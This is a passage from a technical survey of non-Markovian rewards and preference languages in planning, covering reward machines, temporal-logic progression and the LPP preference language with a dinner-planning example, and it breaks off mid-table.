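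- Each extended state is a version of one original state, and each original state has a version for the start of a history, when nothing has happened before.
- If an action leads from state s to state s′ with probability p, then from every version of s it leads to exactly one version of s′, also with probability p.
- A history and its extended counterpart earn the same reward at every step, provided that the counterpart begins in the right starting version.

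For instance, if a quiet moment has a 20% chance of leading to a request, both versions of it must have that chance. Bacchus and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, an optimal policy for the expanded MDP gives an optimal policy for the original process. The robot observes requests and deliveries and updates the label from the table, so it doesn't need a sensor to detect whether somebody is waiting.

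The program thus finds the "somebody waiting" fact that a careful modeller would have added by hand. However, some formulas require exponentially many labels.

### Progression and automata

Another way to build the extended states is to start with a rule about the future and update it as events happen. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, add a symbol $ to temporal logic, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". They also use a weaker form of `until`: `weakUntil(φ, ψ)` requires φ to hold until ψ does, but ψ may never happen. The coffee rule becomes

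`always(requested → next(weakUntil(¬delivered, delivered ∧ $)))`

Call the whole rule A and the `weakUntil` part W. After each state, the program rewrites the rule so that it states only what remains to be satisfied. This rewriting is called progression, and LPP's planner uses a version of it too. For the coffee robot it works as follows:

1. After a quiet moment, A remains A.
2. After a request, the rule becomes A ∧ W, because the next delivery must now earn a reward.
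3. After another quiet moment, it is still A ∧ W.
4. At a delivery, the program first tries the assumption that there is no reward. This makes W false, so the robot must receive the reward. With the reward, W is satisfied and only A remains.

A corresponds to "nobody waiting" and A ∧ W to "somebody waiting", and the method produces the same five extended states. The main difference is that Bacchus and colleagues' method has to examine every state in advance to guarantee the smallest possible MDP, while progression creates extended states only as the planner reaches them. Progression therefore suits planners that explore a small part of a very large MDP.

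But a language about the future also allows strange rules, such as `next(delivered) → $`, which rewards the robot now if it is going to deliver coffee at the next step. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude such rules, and their program reports an error if a rule becomes impossible to satisfy.

The past-looking language cannot express some wishes, such as rewarding every second delivery. The robot would have to keep track of whether the number of deliveries so far is odd or even, and the operators `previously` and `since` cannot express this for histories of arbitrary length. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses a richer logic that includes regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "two deliveries, repeated any number of times".

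Brafman and colleagues turn each reward formula into a finite automaton, which reads the history one step at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the formula is true of the history so far. An extended state consists of the original state and the current state of every automaton. If the user adds a reward formula, the program adds one automaton and leaves the others unchanged. They prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, so is the combined construction.

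With any of these languages, the user also has to decide when the agent receives rewards. One of Brafman and colleagues' example formulas is "every coffee request is eventually followed by coffee". If the robot earns a reward at every step where this is true of the history so far, it can earn rewards all day in an empty building, because the formula is true when nobody has requested coffee.

The timing of rewards also matters for Claire's dinner. Suppose a plan earns 1 after every action that leaves the kitchen clean. The take-out plan earns 2, because the kitchen is clean after she orders and after she eats. The crêpes plan earns 1, because the kitchen is clean only after she washes up. If Claire cares only about the end of the evening, both plans should earn 1. For such cases, Brafman and colleagues add a `stop` action that ends the history, and give rewards only then. The agent has to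 satisfy as many formulas as possible at once, and gets no credit for a formula that was true earlier but is false at the end. However, the agent also gets no guidance along the way, so they suggest giving some of the reward early, when a history makes progress towards satisfying a formula.

These methods were designed for planners that know the transition probabilities. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) applies the same logics to reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from experience.

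### Reward machines

Users can also write the automaton themselves. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2018) introduced *reward machines* for this purpose. Sheila McIlraith, a coauthor of the paper, also helped design LPP.

A later paper by the same group, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), defines a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

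- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. It may be empty.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, depending on the current one and the events that have just occurred.
- δᵣ gives the reward. In a *simple* reward machine, it assigns a number to each combination of machine state and events. In the general version, it assigns a whole Markovian reward function to each machine state.

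A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) determines which events occur when action a takes the agent from s to s′.

In the group's main example, a robot moves around an office on a grid. It should pick up coffee and take it to a particular office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The simple reward machine for this task has two non-terminal states.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
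|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | reaches the coffee, breaks nothing | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | reaches the office, breaks nothing | end | 1 |
| u₁: has coffee | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The robot's location doesn't show whether it has coffee, so the reward for entering the office is non-Markovian. The reward becomes Markovian once we combine the location with the machine state, so standard learning methods apply to the pair (s, u). Bacchus and colleagues' coffee rule is also a small reward machine. It has two states, "nobody waiting" and "somebody waiting", and neither is terminal. It gives a reward of 10 when a delivery moves it from "somebody waiting" to "nobody waiting".

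A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Larger machines can express rewards that depend on a finite set of regular patterns in the history, but not on counts that may grow without limit. Users who prefer formulas can still write them, because a program can translate several formal languages into reward machines, as Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in *LTL and Beyond* (2019).

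Reward machines also help the agent learn faster. A learning agent usually sees only the rewards it receives, but Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the rule behind them, since somebody had to program it. Their method builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a when the environment is in state s and the machine is in state u. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

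r + γ · maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′)

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target. The robot wanders into the office without coffee and earns nothing, so ordinary Q-learning leaves the estimate for that step at 0. But under the reward machine, the same step would have earned 1 and ended the task if the robot had been carrying coffee. The program can therefore raise the estimate for entering the office *with* coffee from 0 to 0.5 before the robot has ever found the coffee.

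Toro Icarte and colleagues call these additional lessons counterfactual experiences. They prove that Q-learning with these experiences still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Another of their methods, which learns each stage of the task separately, lacks this guarantee. It learns to reach the nearest coffee as quickly as possible, even when going to coffee further away would make the whole trip shorter.

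### Quantifiers in reward machines

Ordinary reward machines refer to each object by name, which is awkward for wishes about every object of some kind. Suppose a robot has to visit six yellow checkpoints in any order. An ordinary machine needs a state for each set of checkpoints the robot may already have visited, or 2⁶ = 64 states. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows first-order formulas on a machine's transitions, so "every yellow checkpoint" needs only one transition between two states. The machine keeps a list of the events since it entered its current state, and makes the transition when all the yellow checkpoints are on the list.

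This shortens the specification, but the agent needs as much memory as before. Ardon and colleagues give the agent a yes-or-no marker for each yellow checkpoint, because the agent must know which ones it has visited. With six checkpoints, the markers have the same 64 combinations.

They tested the idea on a grid with coloured checkpoints, using a program that learns both the machine and the behaviour. They compared this program with a similar one for ordinary reward machines and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

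- In the simplest task, the agent had to visit two yellow checkpoints and then a goal. PPO failed, and a version of PPO with memory did well without finding the best policy. Both reward-machine programs found it, and the first-order one was faster.
- Another task required any green checkpoint except one, and then the goal, without touching lava. The two kinds of machine had the same number of states, and the programs performed about equally well.
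- The hardest task was to visit any blue checkpoint, then every yellow one, then checkpoint 7, then the goal. The program for ordinary machines ran out of time. The first-order program did as well as it did with a machine written by hand.

The first-order machine could also be reused. After learning the task with two yellow checkpoints, the agent learned versions with four or six much faster than it did from scratch.

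These machines are still less expressive than the first-order language of LPP. Each "some" or "every" applies to a single basic fact, so a variable can't connect two events. Claire can ask to cook something and later eat something, but to ask to eat the same thing she cooked, she has to list the dishes one by one.

### Noisy rewards and learned memory

Rewards may also vary by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; a longer version of a 2022 conference paper) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and then take it to market. The order of events matters, but the price depends on the market and the purity of the ore. Each transition in a *stochastic* reward machine therefore has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number.

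Random variation in rewards matters little if the agent already has the reward machine, because the best policy depends only on the average reward of each transition. It causes problems when the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. A program designed for exact rewards treats every fluctuation as a new pattern, and either finds no machine that fits or builds an enormous one.

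Corazza and colleagues assume the agent knows a limit on the size of the noise. Their program looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within that limit of the observed ones. When a new history doesn't fit, it first tries to adjust the averages, and looks for a new machine only if that fails. They prove that it eventually finds an optimal policy, unless the noise makes rewards with different averages too hard to tell apart. For example, if the noise limit is 0.5, the program can't reliably distinguish rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 from rewards between 0 and 1, even though the first have a lower average.

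In ten runs on the mining task, the program found the best policy sooner than a simpler method that replayed each surprising history 20 times and averaged the results. An earlier method that assumed exact rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, where the same history rarely occurs twice, the averaging method stalled because it needed repeats. Without the noise, all three methods performed equally well.

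An agent can also learn what to remember without any formula or machine. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), the agent has an internal state Sₜ, which it updates after each observation Oₜ, and it chooses its action Aₜ from that state alone. One neural network controls the updates and another controls the actions. The method trains both to increase the expected total reward J, using the formula

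∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) ]

Here π is the probability of the new internal state and action, Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the networks. In effect, the method treats updating the memory as another kind of action, so an update becomes more likely if high rewards tend to follow it.

Kar and colleagues prove that training converges, though not necessarily to the best policy. They compared their method with two others that train the memory to predict future observations. Taking the best policy from each of ten runs per task, their method had the highest median score on all five tasks. But the tasks mostly involve hidden facts about the world, such as the wear on a machine or the position of a pole, rather than wishes about the order of events. They also didn't compare the method with reward machines. Nobody has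 to specify a memory, but somebody still has to supply a reward for each history during training, and a user can't check the resulting networks line by line as she could the table for the coffee example.

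## The view that users should rank kinds of plan in first-order logic

With rewards on histories, the user still has to choose numbers, and the agent adds them up. Bienvenu and colleagues keep the temporal formulas but make adding up numbers optional. In their language, LPP, a user ranks kinds of plan from best to worst and gives each a level showing how far it falls short of the ideal. The planner then looks for the plan that falls short least. They chose levels partly because they expect levels to be easier for people to supply than numeric utilities.

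### PP, the language behind LPP

LPP grew out of PP, which Son and Pontelli introduced in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*. In their travel example, a trip with three legs and ten ways to cover each has 1,000 possible plans, and a planner given only the destination might propose walking the whole way. A millionaire would rather take taxis. If the goal required taxis and none were available, there would be no plan, but a millionaire who only prefers taxis could still walk.

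PP has three layers. A *basic desire* is a temporal formula that is true or false of a plan. An *atomic preference* is a chain of desires in order of importance, written φ₁ ◁ φ₂ ◁ φ₃. Of two plans, the preferred one satisfies the first desire in the chain on which they differ. A *general preference* combines chains using "&", "|" and "!", where "!" reverses a preference.

A single chain never leaves two plans unranked, but combinations often do. Under Ψ₁ & Ψ₂, one plan is better than another only if it is strictly better under both Ψ₁ and Ψ₂. Son and Pontelli consider someone who is going to school by way of a coffee shop and has two desires, always to use the fastest transport available (a taxi) and always to use the cheapest (walking). To be better on both time and cost, a plan would have to satisfy both desires, which is impossible, so "time & cost" ranks no plan above any other.

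Bienvenu and colleagues keep the layers but let them include variables that stand for objects, levels that show how much better one alternative is than the next, and preferences that apply only under a condition. They also redefine "&" and "|" so that a user can compare any two plans.

### Translating formulas into the situation calculus

The bottom layer of LPP consists of *trajectory property formulas*, which have the same role as basic desires in PP. These are temporal formulas like the ones that described Claire's dinner, such as `always(at(home))`.

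Each formula abbreviates a statement in the situation calculus. The notation comes from Gabaldon (2004). *Precondition Control and the Progression Algorithm* uses it to write advice that helps a planner discard bad partial plans, such as the advice not to put the tools away until they are no longer needed. The expression φ[s, s′] means that φ is true of the stretch from situation s to situation s′. The expression s ⊑ s′ means that s is the same as s′ or comes before it, so performing zero or more actions in s leads to s′.

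| Formula | Translation over the stretch from s to s′ |
|---|---|
| `f` (a fluent) | f holds in s |
| `final(f)` | f holds in s′ |
| `occ(a)` | do(a, s) ⊑ s′ |
| `next(φ)` | for some action a, do(a, s) ⊑ s′ and φ[do(a, s), s′] |
| `eventually(φ)` | for some t with s ⊑ t ⊑ s′, φ[t, s′] |
| `always(φ)` | for every t with s ⊑ t ⊑ s′, φ[t, s′] |
| `until(φ, ψ)` | for some t with s ⊑ t ⊑ s′, ψ[t, s′], and φ[u, s′] for every u from s up to but not including t |

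The translation of `occ(a)` works because a situation is a list of actions. If do(a, s) equals s′ or comes before it, then a is the first action after s. In `until`, φ must hold only before t, so `until(¬sated, sated)` is true of any plan in which Claire ends up full. If φ also had to hold at t, she would have to be full and not full at once.

Claire's wish to cook and later wash up was `∃x eventually(occ(cook(x)) ∧ eventually(occ(cleanDishes)))`. Over a plan that starts in S₀ and ends in s, this becomes

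∃x ∃t ( S₀ ⊑ t ⊑ s ∧ do(cook(x), t) ⊑ s ∧ ∃u ( t ⊑ u ⊑ s ∧ do(cleanDishes, u) ⊑ s ) )

For the crêpes plan, x is crêpes, t is S₀, and u is the situation after she has cooked and eaten. For spaghetti at home, there is no suitable u. The statement contains no temporal operators, so the axioms about cooking and washing up are enough to determine whether it is true.

A plan s satisfies φ if D ⊨ φ[S₀, s], where D is the set of axioms. If it does, φ has the best possible *weight* for that plan, which is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise φ has the worst, which is 1. Bienvenu and colleagues assume that the axioms describe the initial situation completely, so that either φ[S₀, s] or its negation follows from them. Without that assumption, a formula and its negation could both have the worst weight. If the axioms left open whether Claire has the ingredients for spaghetti, for example, neither "she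 has them" nor "she doesn't" would follow, and both would have a weight of 1.

### Levels for alternatives

An atomic preference in LPP is a chain of trajectory property formulas, each tagged with a level:

φ₀[v₀] ≫ φ₁[v₁] ≫ … ≫ φₙ[vₙ]

The levels come from an ordered set V with a best and a worst element, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 or a list of words running from best to worst. The first level, v₀, must be the best element of V, and the levels must get worse along the chain. A plan's weight is the level of the first formula in the chain that it satisfies, or the worst element of V if it satisfies none.

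Bienvenu and colleagues give Claire two such preferences. P10 is about food:

`eventually(occ(eat(spaghetti)))`[0] ≫ `eventually(occ(eat(pizza)))`[0.4] ≫ `eventually(occ(eat(crêpes)))`[0.5]

P11 is about time and trouble. To keep it short, let

- *takeout* be `∃x∃y eventually(occ(orderTakeout(x, y)))`
- *cooks* be `∃x eventually(occ(cook(x)))`
- *restaurant* be `∃x∃y eventually(occ(orderRestaurant(x, y)))`
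- *home* be `always(at(home))`

P11 is then

*takeout*[0] ≫ *cooks* ∧ *home*[0.2] ≫ *restaurant*[0.7] ≫ *cooks* ∧ ¬*home*[0.9]

The levels can show how much better one option is than another, which an order can't. For example, Claire likes spaghetti much better than pizza, but pizza only slightly better than crêpes. Take-out and cooking with what she has are both fairly convenient, and everything that involves leaving home is much worse.

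LPP's chains also work differently from PP's. Suppose Claire eats both pizza and crêpes. In LPP this is as good as eating only pizza, because only the first satisfied formula counts. In a PP chain with the same desires, eating both is better, because the two evenings tie on spaghetti and on pizza, and the crêpes break the tie. The foods in P10 are alternatives, so LPP's reading is closer to what Claire means.

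Tacos aren't on Claire's list, so an evening of tacos gets a food weight of 1, the fixed worst end of the scale, even if she would enjoy them nearly as much as crêpes. If she is content with anything, she can add a last alternative that is always true, such as `sated ∨ ¬sated`, with a level of 0.6.

Other languages also list fallbacks and mark how bad each is. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), the task is to pick up bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If that is impossible, the user accepts bread from a local bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from the nearest shop for 7, or no ice cream for 12. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) combines temporal logic with a logic of ranked alternatives and measures satisfaction on a scale between 0 and 1.

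### Combining preferences

The next layer consists of *general preferences*. An atomic preference is already a general preference, and users can build others in three ways:

- Ψ₁ & Ψ₂ has the larger of the two weights, so a plan is only as good as its worst feature.
- Ψ₁ | Ψ₂ has the smaller of the two weights, so a plan is as good as its best feature.
- γ : Ψ applies Ψ only if the condition γ is true. If γ is false, the weight is the best possible.

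For formulas that can only be true or false, "&" and "|" reduce to the ordinary "and" and "or". Here are the weights of Claire's four plans, which Bienvenu and colleagues call s₁ to s₄.

| Plan | P10: food | P11: time | P10 & P11 | P10 \| P11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: crêpes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| s₂: spaghetti at home | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| s₃: restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| s₄: take-out | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

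The crêpes plan satisfies only the last food on the list, so P10 gives it 0.5. Claire doesn't order take-out, but she cooks without leaving home, so P11 gives it 0.2. If she wants to satisfy both preferences, the take-out plan is best, followed by crêpes, the restaurant and spaghetti at home. If satisfying either is enough, the crêpes plan is worst and the other three are equally good.

PP's operators would rank far fewer of the six pairs of plans. Under PP's "&", Claire prefers take-out to crêpes because it is better for both food and time, and the other five pairs are unranked. PP's "|" also lets one plan beat another if it is better on one preference and tied on the other. This adds one pair, because the restaurant serves the same spaghetti with less trouble than cooking it. Bienvenu and colleagues also object that PP's "|" doesn't behave like "or", since a plan that fully satisfies one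 of two preferences should satisfy their disjunction. The restaurant plan has Claire's favourite food, but in PP it is not comparable to the crêpes plan under "food | time".

The conditional is useful when a wish depends on circumstances. Bienvenu and colleagues' example is that if Claire has the ingredients at the start for something she can make, she prefers to stay in and cook:

`∃x(hasIngredients(x) ∧ knowsHowToMake(x))` : *cooks* ∧ *home*

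Claire has the ingredients for crêpes, so the condition is true. The crêpes plan has a weight of 0 and the other three have 1. If her cupboard were empty, all plans would have 0, and this preference would not affect her choice. A graded preference can also follow the colon. For example, Claire might care about P10 only if she is hungry. An evening of pizza would have a weight of 0.4 if she is hungry and 0 if she is not.

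A last layer, *aggregated preferences*, combines general preferences by priority (`lex`), by comparing their sorted weights (`leximin`) or by adding the weights (`sum`).

Because the levels are totally ordered, any two plans either have equal weights or one is better than the other. LPP therefore can't express a partial order, in which some plans are incomparable. Bienvenu and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that decision theory also assumes any two options can be compared, and that the restriction makes plans easy to compare. In some languages that allow incomparable outcomes, deciding which of two outcomes is better is computationally hard (NP-complete). In LPP, the program only has to check which formulas each plan satisfies and compare the resulting weights.

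Other researchers deliberately allow gaps in a user's ranking. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) lets a user rank two temporal goals above a third without ranking the two against each other. LPP can't record that Claire hasn't made up her mind between two alternatives. If she gives them the same level, they count as equally good, so a third plan slightly better than one is also slightly better than the other.

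### A better plan than take-out

Take-out is the best of the four plans under P10 & P11, but a fifth plan is better. Claire drives to the Italian restaurant, orders spaghetti, eats it, drives home and orders a pizza that she doesn't eat. P10 gives 0 because she has eaten spaghetti, and P11 gives 0 because she has ordered take-out at some point. The combined weight is 0, so under Bienvenu and colleagues' definitions this is an *ideal* plan, one that fully satisfies all the user's preferences.

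The plan meets every precondition in the dinner domain and achieves the goal. It ranks highest because *takeout* is true of any evening on which Claire orders take-out, whatever else she does. She presumably meant an evening on which she gets her dinner that way and doesn't have to go out.

Replacing the first alternative in P11 with *takeout* ∧ *home* fixes the problem. The new plan then counts as a restaurant evening and has a weight of 0.7, and any other plan that involves leaving home has a weight of 0.7 or worse. Claire can't get spaghetti without leaving home, so the best possible weight for staying home is 0.4, and the take-out plan is optimal.

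A ranking can thus go wrong in the same way as a reward for capturing chess pieces. The levels were reasonable, but one of the formulas was true of plans the user had not thought of. In LPP the mistake is at least easy to find, because the planner can report which alternative a plan satisfied.

### Objects without names

Temporal formulas without quantifiers need a separate name for every action. PP's users can write variables, but only as shorthand for a list of named cases. In the dinner domain there are two ways to order take-out, pizza from one place and sweet and sour pork from another, so a PP user could write *takeout* as a disjunction of the two. If a third restaurant starts delivering, the user has to add a case to the list, whereas the quantified formula already covers the new restaurant.

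Bienvenu and colleagues consider this especially important for planners that learn about objects as they go. A travel planner may find out which flights and hotels exist only by querying web services, after the user has stated her preferences. She can still ask for a direct flight with

`∃x eventually(occ(book(x)) ∧ direct(x))`

When the planner finds a flight and determines that it is direct, the formula applies to it, even though nobody could have listed the flight by name beforehand.

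Variables can also connect events. In FORM's reward machines, each quantifier applies to a single fact, so "eat the same dish she cooked" required a list of dishes. In LPP, it can be written as `∃x eventually(occ(cook(x)) ∧ eventually(occ(eat(x))))`. The formula `∀x always(¬occ(eat(x)) ∨ vegetarian(x))` is true if everything Claire eats is vegetarian. With `∃x` instead of `∀x`, it would be true if there were some dish she never eats.

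Quantifiers don't help with counting. Suppose Claire wants all her ingredients to be fresh, and compares a meal with five fresh and two frozen ingredients to one with one fresh and six frozen. In LPP, both meals violate "every ingredient is fresh", so the formula doesn't distinguish them. PDDL3, a language created for a planning competition in 2006, can count the violations, and Bienvenu and colleagues suggest adding the same feature to LPP. But they also note that if the meals have different numbers of ingredients, the comparison should use the proportion of violations, which PDDL3 can't express. PDDL3 can also express clock times, such as dinner between eight and nine, while LPP can express preferences about actions and nest temporal operators to any depth.

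Quantifiers in LPP make preferences shorter to write but do not always make planning easier. Bienvenu and colleagues restrict their planner to problems with finitely many objects.

### Preferences inside the theory

Situations are terms in the language of the situation calculus, just like dishes and restaurants, so formulas can refer to them and quantify over them. Bienvenu and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that, at least with finitely many levels, a user can therefore define "s is at least as good as s′" inside the language. For Claire's food preference, the definition is a conjunction of three statements:

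- if she eats spaghetti in s′, she eats spaghetti in s;
- if she eats spaghetti or pizza in s′, she eats spaghetti or pizza in s;
- if she eats spaghetti, pizza or crêpes in s′, she eats one of the three in s.

Each "she eats" is short for a translated formula such as `eventually(occ(eat(pizza)))`[S₀, s]. Call the whole conjunction AtLeastAsGood(s, s′). The claim that no plan is better than the restaurant plan s₃ for food is then an ordinary statement about situations:

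D ⊨ ∀s ( executable(s) ∧ G(s) → AtLeastAsGood(s₃, s) )

This follows from the axioms, because Claire eats spaghetti in s₃. There are infinitely many other plans, since Claire can always drive to the store and back once more, but nobody has to list them. A similar definition for P10 & P11 would show the problem with the original time preference. The claim that take-out is at least as good as every other plan would not follow from the axioms, because the evening with the uneaten pizza would be a counterexample.

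First-order logic can also express general claims about preferences, for example that every plan in which Claire leaves home is worse than some plan in which she stays. With a reward function, the axioms of an MDP specify which states can follow which, but one compares two histories outside those axioms, by calculating their returns. Bienvenu and colleagues see expressing preferences in the logic as an advantage for tasks other than planning, such as diagnosing system faults or working out software requirements.

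### Programs as wishes

People often describe what they want as activities made up of many actions, such as dining out. To express these preferences, Bienvenu and colleagues extend LPP with programs in Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus. A Golog program can contain sequences, tests, loops and "if … then … else" statements, and can leave choices to the planner.

Their program for making a meal at home, which they call G2, has five steps:

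1. Choose a meal m that Claire knows how to make.
2. Perform any actions, or none.
3. Check that she has the ingredients for m.
4. Cook m.
5. Eat m.

The second step leaves it to the planner to find a way of getting the ingredients. Let Do(δ, s, t) mean that program δ, started in situation s, can finish in situation t. The extension adds two kinds of trajectory property formula:

- `occC(δ)`[s, s′] is true if Do(δ, s, t) for some t with s ⊑ t ⊑ s′. In other words, the plan begins with a complete run of the program.
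- `afterC(δ, φ)`[s, s′] is true if φ[t, s′] holds for every such t. In other words, whenever a run that begins at s finishes, φ is true of the rest of the plan.

`occC(G2)` is true of the crêpes plan, where Claire needs no extra actions in step 2, and of the plan for spaghetti at home, where she drives to the store, buys the ingredients and drives back. It is false of the restaurant and take-out plans. Bienvenu and colleagues combine the same program with a wish about washing up:

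`afterC(G2, eventually(occ(cleanDishes)))`

This is true of the crêpes plan and false of spaghetti at home, where the dishes stay dirty. It is also true of the restaurant and take-out plans, because Claire never runs the program, so there is nothing to follow up. Only the crêpes plan satisfies both formulas.

Programs can be stricter than they look. In G2, eating has to come immediately after cooking. If Claire cooks crêpes, orders a pizza, eats the crêpes and leaves the dishes, she hasn't run G2, so she counts as having satisfied the wish about washing up because it doesn't apply. Adding another "any actions, or none" between steps 4 and 5 fixes this. But Golog's loops can describe patterns that the temporal operators can't, such as "two deliveries, repeated any number of times".

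The rest of the language doesn't change. A user can put these formulas into a chain with levels and combine the chain with others using "&" and "|". Sohrabi, Prokoshyna and McIlraith (2009) also combine Golog with preferences, to assemble web services, but there every solution must meet the program's requirements, and the user's preferences help to choose among its possible runs. With `occC`, running the program is itself an optional preference.

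### Comparing two histories directly

LPP gives each plan a weight and then compares the weights. Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits, in *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, compare histories in pairs. Their formulas refer to time points, so that f(3) means that f holds at time 3. They also carry a label, *h* for the history that is at least as preferred and *l* for the other. The formula

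(h : ∃i f(i)) ∧ (l : ∀i ¬f(i))

expresses a preference for histories in which f is true at some point over histories in which it never is.

A pairwise formula can also compare *when* something happens. Let first(f, i) mean that f is true at time i and at no earlier time. Schaub and colleagues express "the earlier f becomes true, the better" as

∃i ∃j ( l : first(f, i) ∧ h : first(f, j) ∧ j < i )

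If f is `sated` and each action takes one unit of time, Claire is full at time 2 with take-out and at time 3 in the restaurant. With j = 2 and i = 3, the formula is true, and take-out is better.

This wish is harder to express in LPP. Each preference contains finitely many formulas that are true or false of a plan, so it can distinguish only finitely many ranks. But *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) points out that "the sooner it rains, the better" requires infinitely many, one for each day on which it might first rain. In LPP, Claire would have to write a chain such as "full after two actions, three actions, four actions" and stop somewhere. If her plans have a maximum length, the chain can cover them all, but it needs one alternative for each step.

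The freedom to write any comparison also means that a formula about two histories need not define a sensible order. It might rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If there are several formulas, somebody also has to decide how to combine them, and Schaub and colleagues describe more than one way. Suppose Claire would like to stay at home, to have a clean kitchen at the end and to eat spaghetti. The take-out plan satisfies the first two wishes and spaghetti at home only the third. Take-out is better if we count satisfied wishes, but neither plan is better if one has to satisfy everything that the other does and more. In LPP the user decides how to combine her wishes when she writes the preference, and the result is always a complete order.

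Bienvenu and colleagues acknowledge that Schaub and colleagues' language can express trajectory property formulas when there are finitely many objects. They argue that it can't express LPP's atomic preferences, because it has no way to state how strong a preference is. This is true of the basic language. But Schaub and colleagues also add conditional values, written (φ ? a : b), which equal a if φ is true and b otherwise. They use them to add up rainfall or the cost of actions, and the same device can express Claire's levels. If we multiply the levels by ten, her food preference becomes

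food = (spaghetti ? 0 : (pizza ? 4 : (crêpes ? 5 : 10)))

where each name stands for the formula that she eats that dish at some point. The preference is then h : food ≤ l : food. If *trouble* is the corresponding value for P11, "&" becomes (food > trouble ? food : trouble), which is the larger of the two.

So the extended framework can also express levels, though its users would have to write out the nested conditions that LPP's notation abbreviates. But its quantifiers range only over time points, not over objects, so a traveller who wants a direct flight still has to name every direct flight in advance.

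## How a planner finds the plan a user prefers

A planner can't find the best plan by scoring every one, because there are infinitely many. Bienvenu and colleagues wrote a planner, PPLAN, that builds plans one action at a time and works out how good each unfinished plan could still become.

### Rewriting a wish after each action

Like the coffee robot's planner, PPLAN uses progression to reduce each formula to what remains to be satisfied, so it does not reread the whole history after every action. In the table, ρ(φ) is the result of progressing φ through the current situation.

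| Formula | After progression |
|---|---|
| a fact f | TRUE if f holds now, otherwise FALSE |
| `occ(a)` | `occLast(a)` |
| `occLast(a)` | TRUE if the latest action was a, otherwise FALSE |
| `final(f)` | `final(f)` |
| `next(φ)` | φ |
| `always(φ)` | ρ(φ) ∧ `always(φ)` |
| `eventually(φ)` | ρ(φ) ∨ `eventually(φ)` |
| `until(φ, ψ)` | ρ(ψ) ∨ (ρ(φ) ∧ `until(φ, ψ)`) |
| ∃x φ(x) | ρ(φ(c₁)) ∨ ρ(φ(c₂)) ∨ …, with one part for each object |
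| ∀x φ(x) | ρ(φ(c₁)) ∧ ρ(φ(c₂)) ∧ …, with one part for each object |

Progression applies separately to each part of a formula built with "and", "or" or "not". The extra formula `occLast(a)` is necessary because `occ(a)` concerns the next action, which the planner has not yet chosen. The planner uses `occLast(a)` to check at the following step whether that action was `a`.

Claire wants to cook a dish and later wash up. In one plan, she cooks crêpes, eats them and cleans the dishes. The quantifier "for some dish" in her wish expands into one alternative per dish, and we follow the one for crêpes. We write *wash* for `eventually(occ(cleanDishes))` and *wish* for `eventually(occ(cook(crêpes)) ∧ wash)`.

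1. In the initial situation, *wish* becomes (`occLast(cook(crêpes))` ∧ *wash*) ∨ *wish*. Either Claire cooks crêpes now and washes up later, or the whole sequence comes later.
2. Claire cooks crêpes. `occLast(cook(crêpes))` becomes TRUE, and *wash* becomes `occLast(cleanDishes)` ∨ *wash*. The planner can drop the alternative in which she cooks again later, because that also includes washing up. What remains is `occLast(cleanDishes)` ∨ *wash*.
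3. She eats. `occLast(cleanDishes)` becomes FALSE, and *wash* again becomes `occLast(cleanDishes)` ∨ *wash*.
4. She cleans the dishes, and the plan ends. The planner now evaluates the formula instead of progressing it. The latest action was cleanDishes, so the formula is true.

If Claire had driven to the store instead of cleaning, both parts would be false at the end. From step 2 onward, the planner doesn't need a record that she cooked, because the formula shows that only the washing-up is missing.

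Bienvenu and colleagues prove that progression preserves meaning. Let s be a plan with at least one action, let s′ be the same plan without its last action, and let ρ\*(φ) be the result of progressing φ through every situation from S₀ to s′. Then

D ⊨ φ[S₀, s] if and only if D ⊨ ρ\*(φ)[s, s]

The left side concerns the whole history, while the right side concerns only its last situation. To progress a chain or a combination of chains, the planner progresses each formula in it and leaves the levels unchanged. The weight of a plan therefore equals the weight of the progressed preference in the final situation.

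### Optimistic and pessimistic weights

PPLAN chooses which unfinished plan to extend by calculating two weights for each. It calculates the *optimistic* weight as if everything not yet ruled out will happen, and the *pessimistic* weight as if everything not yet secured will fail.

| Formula, for a fact or action φ | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
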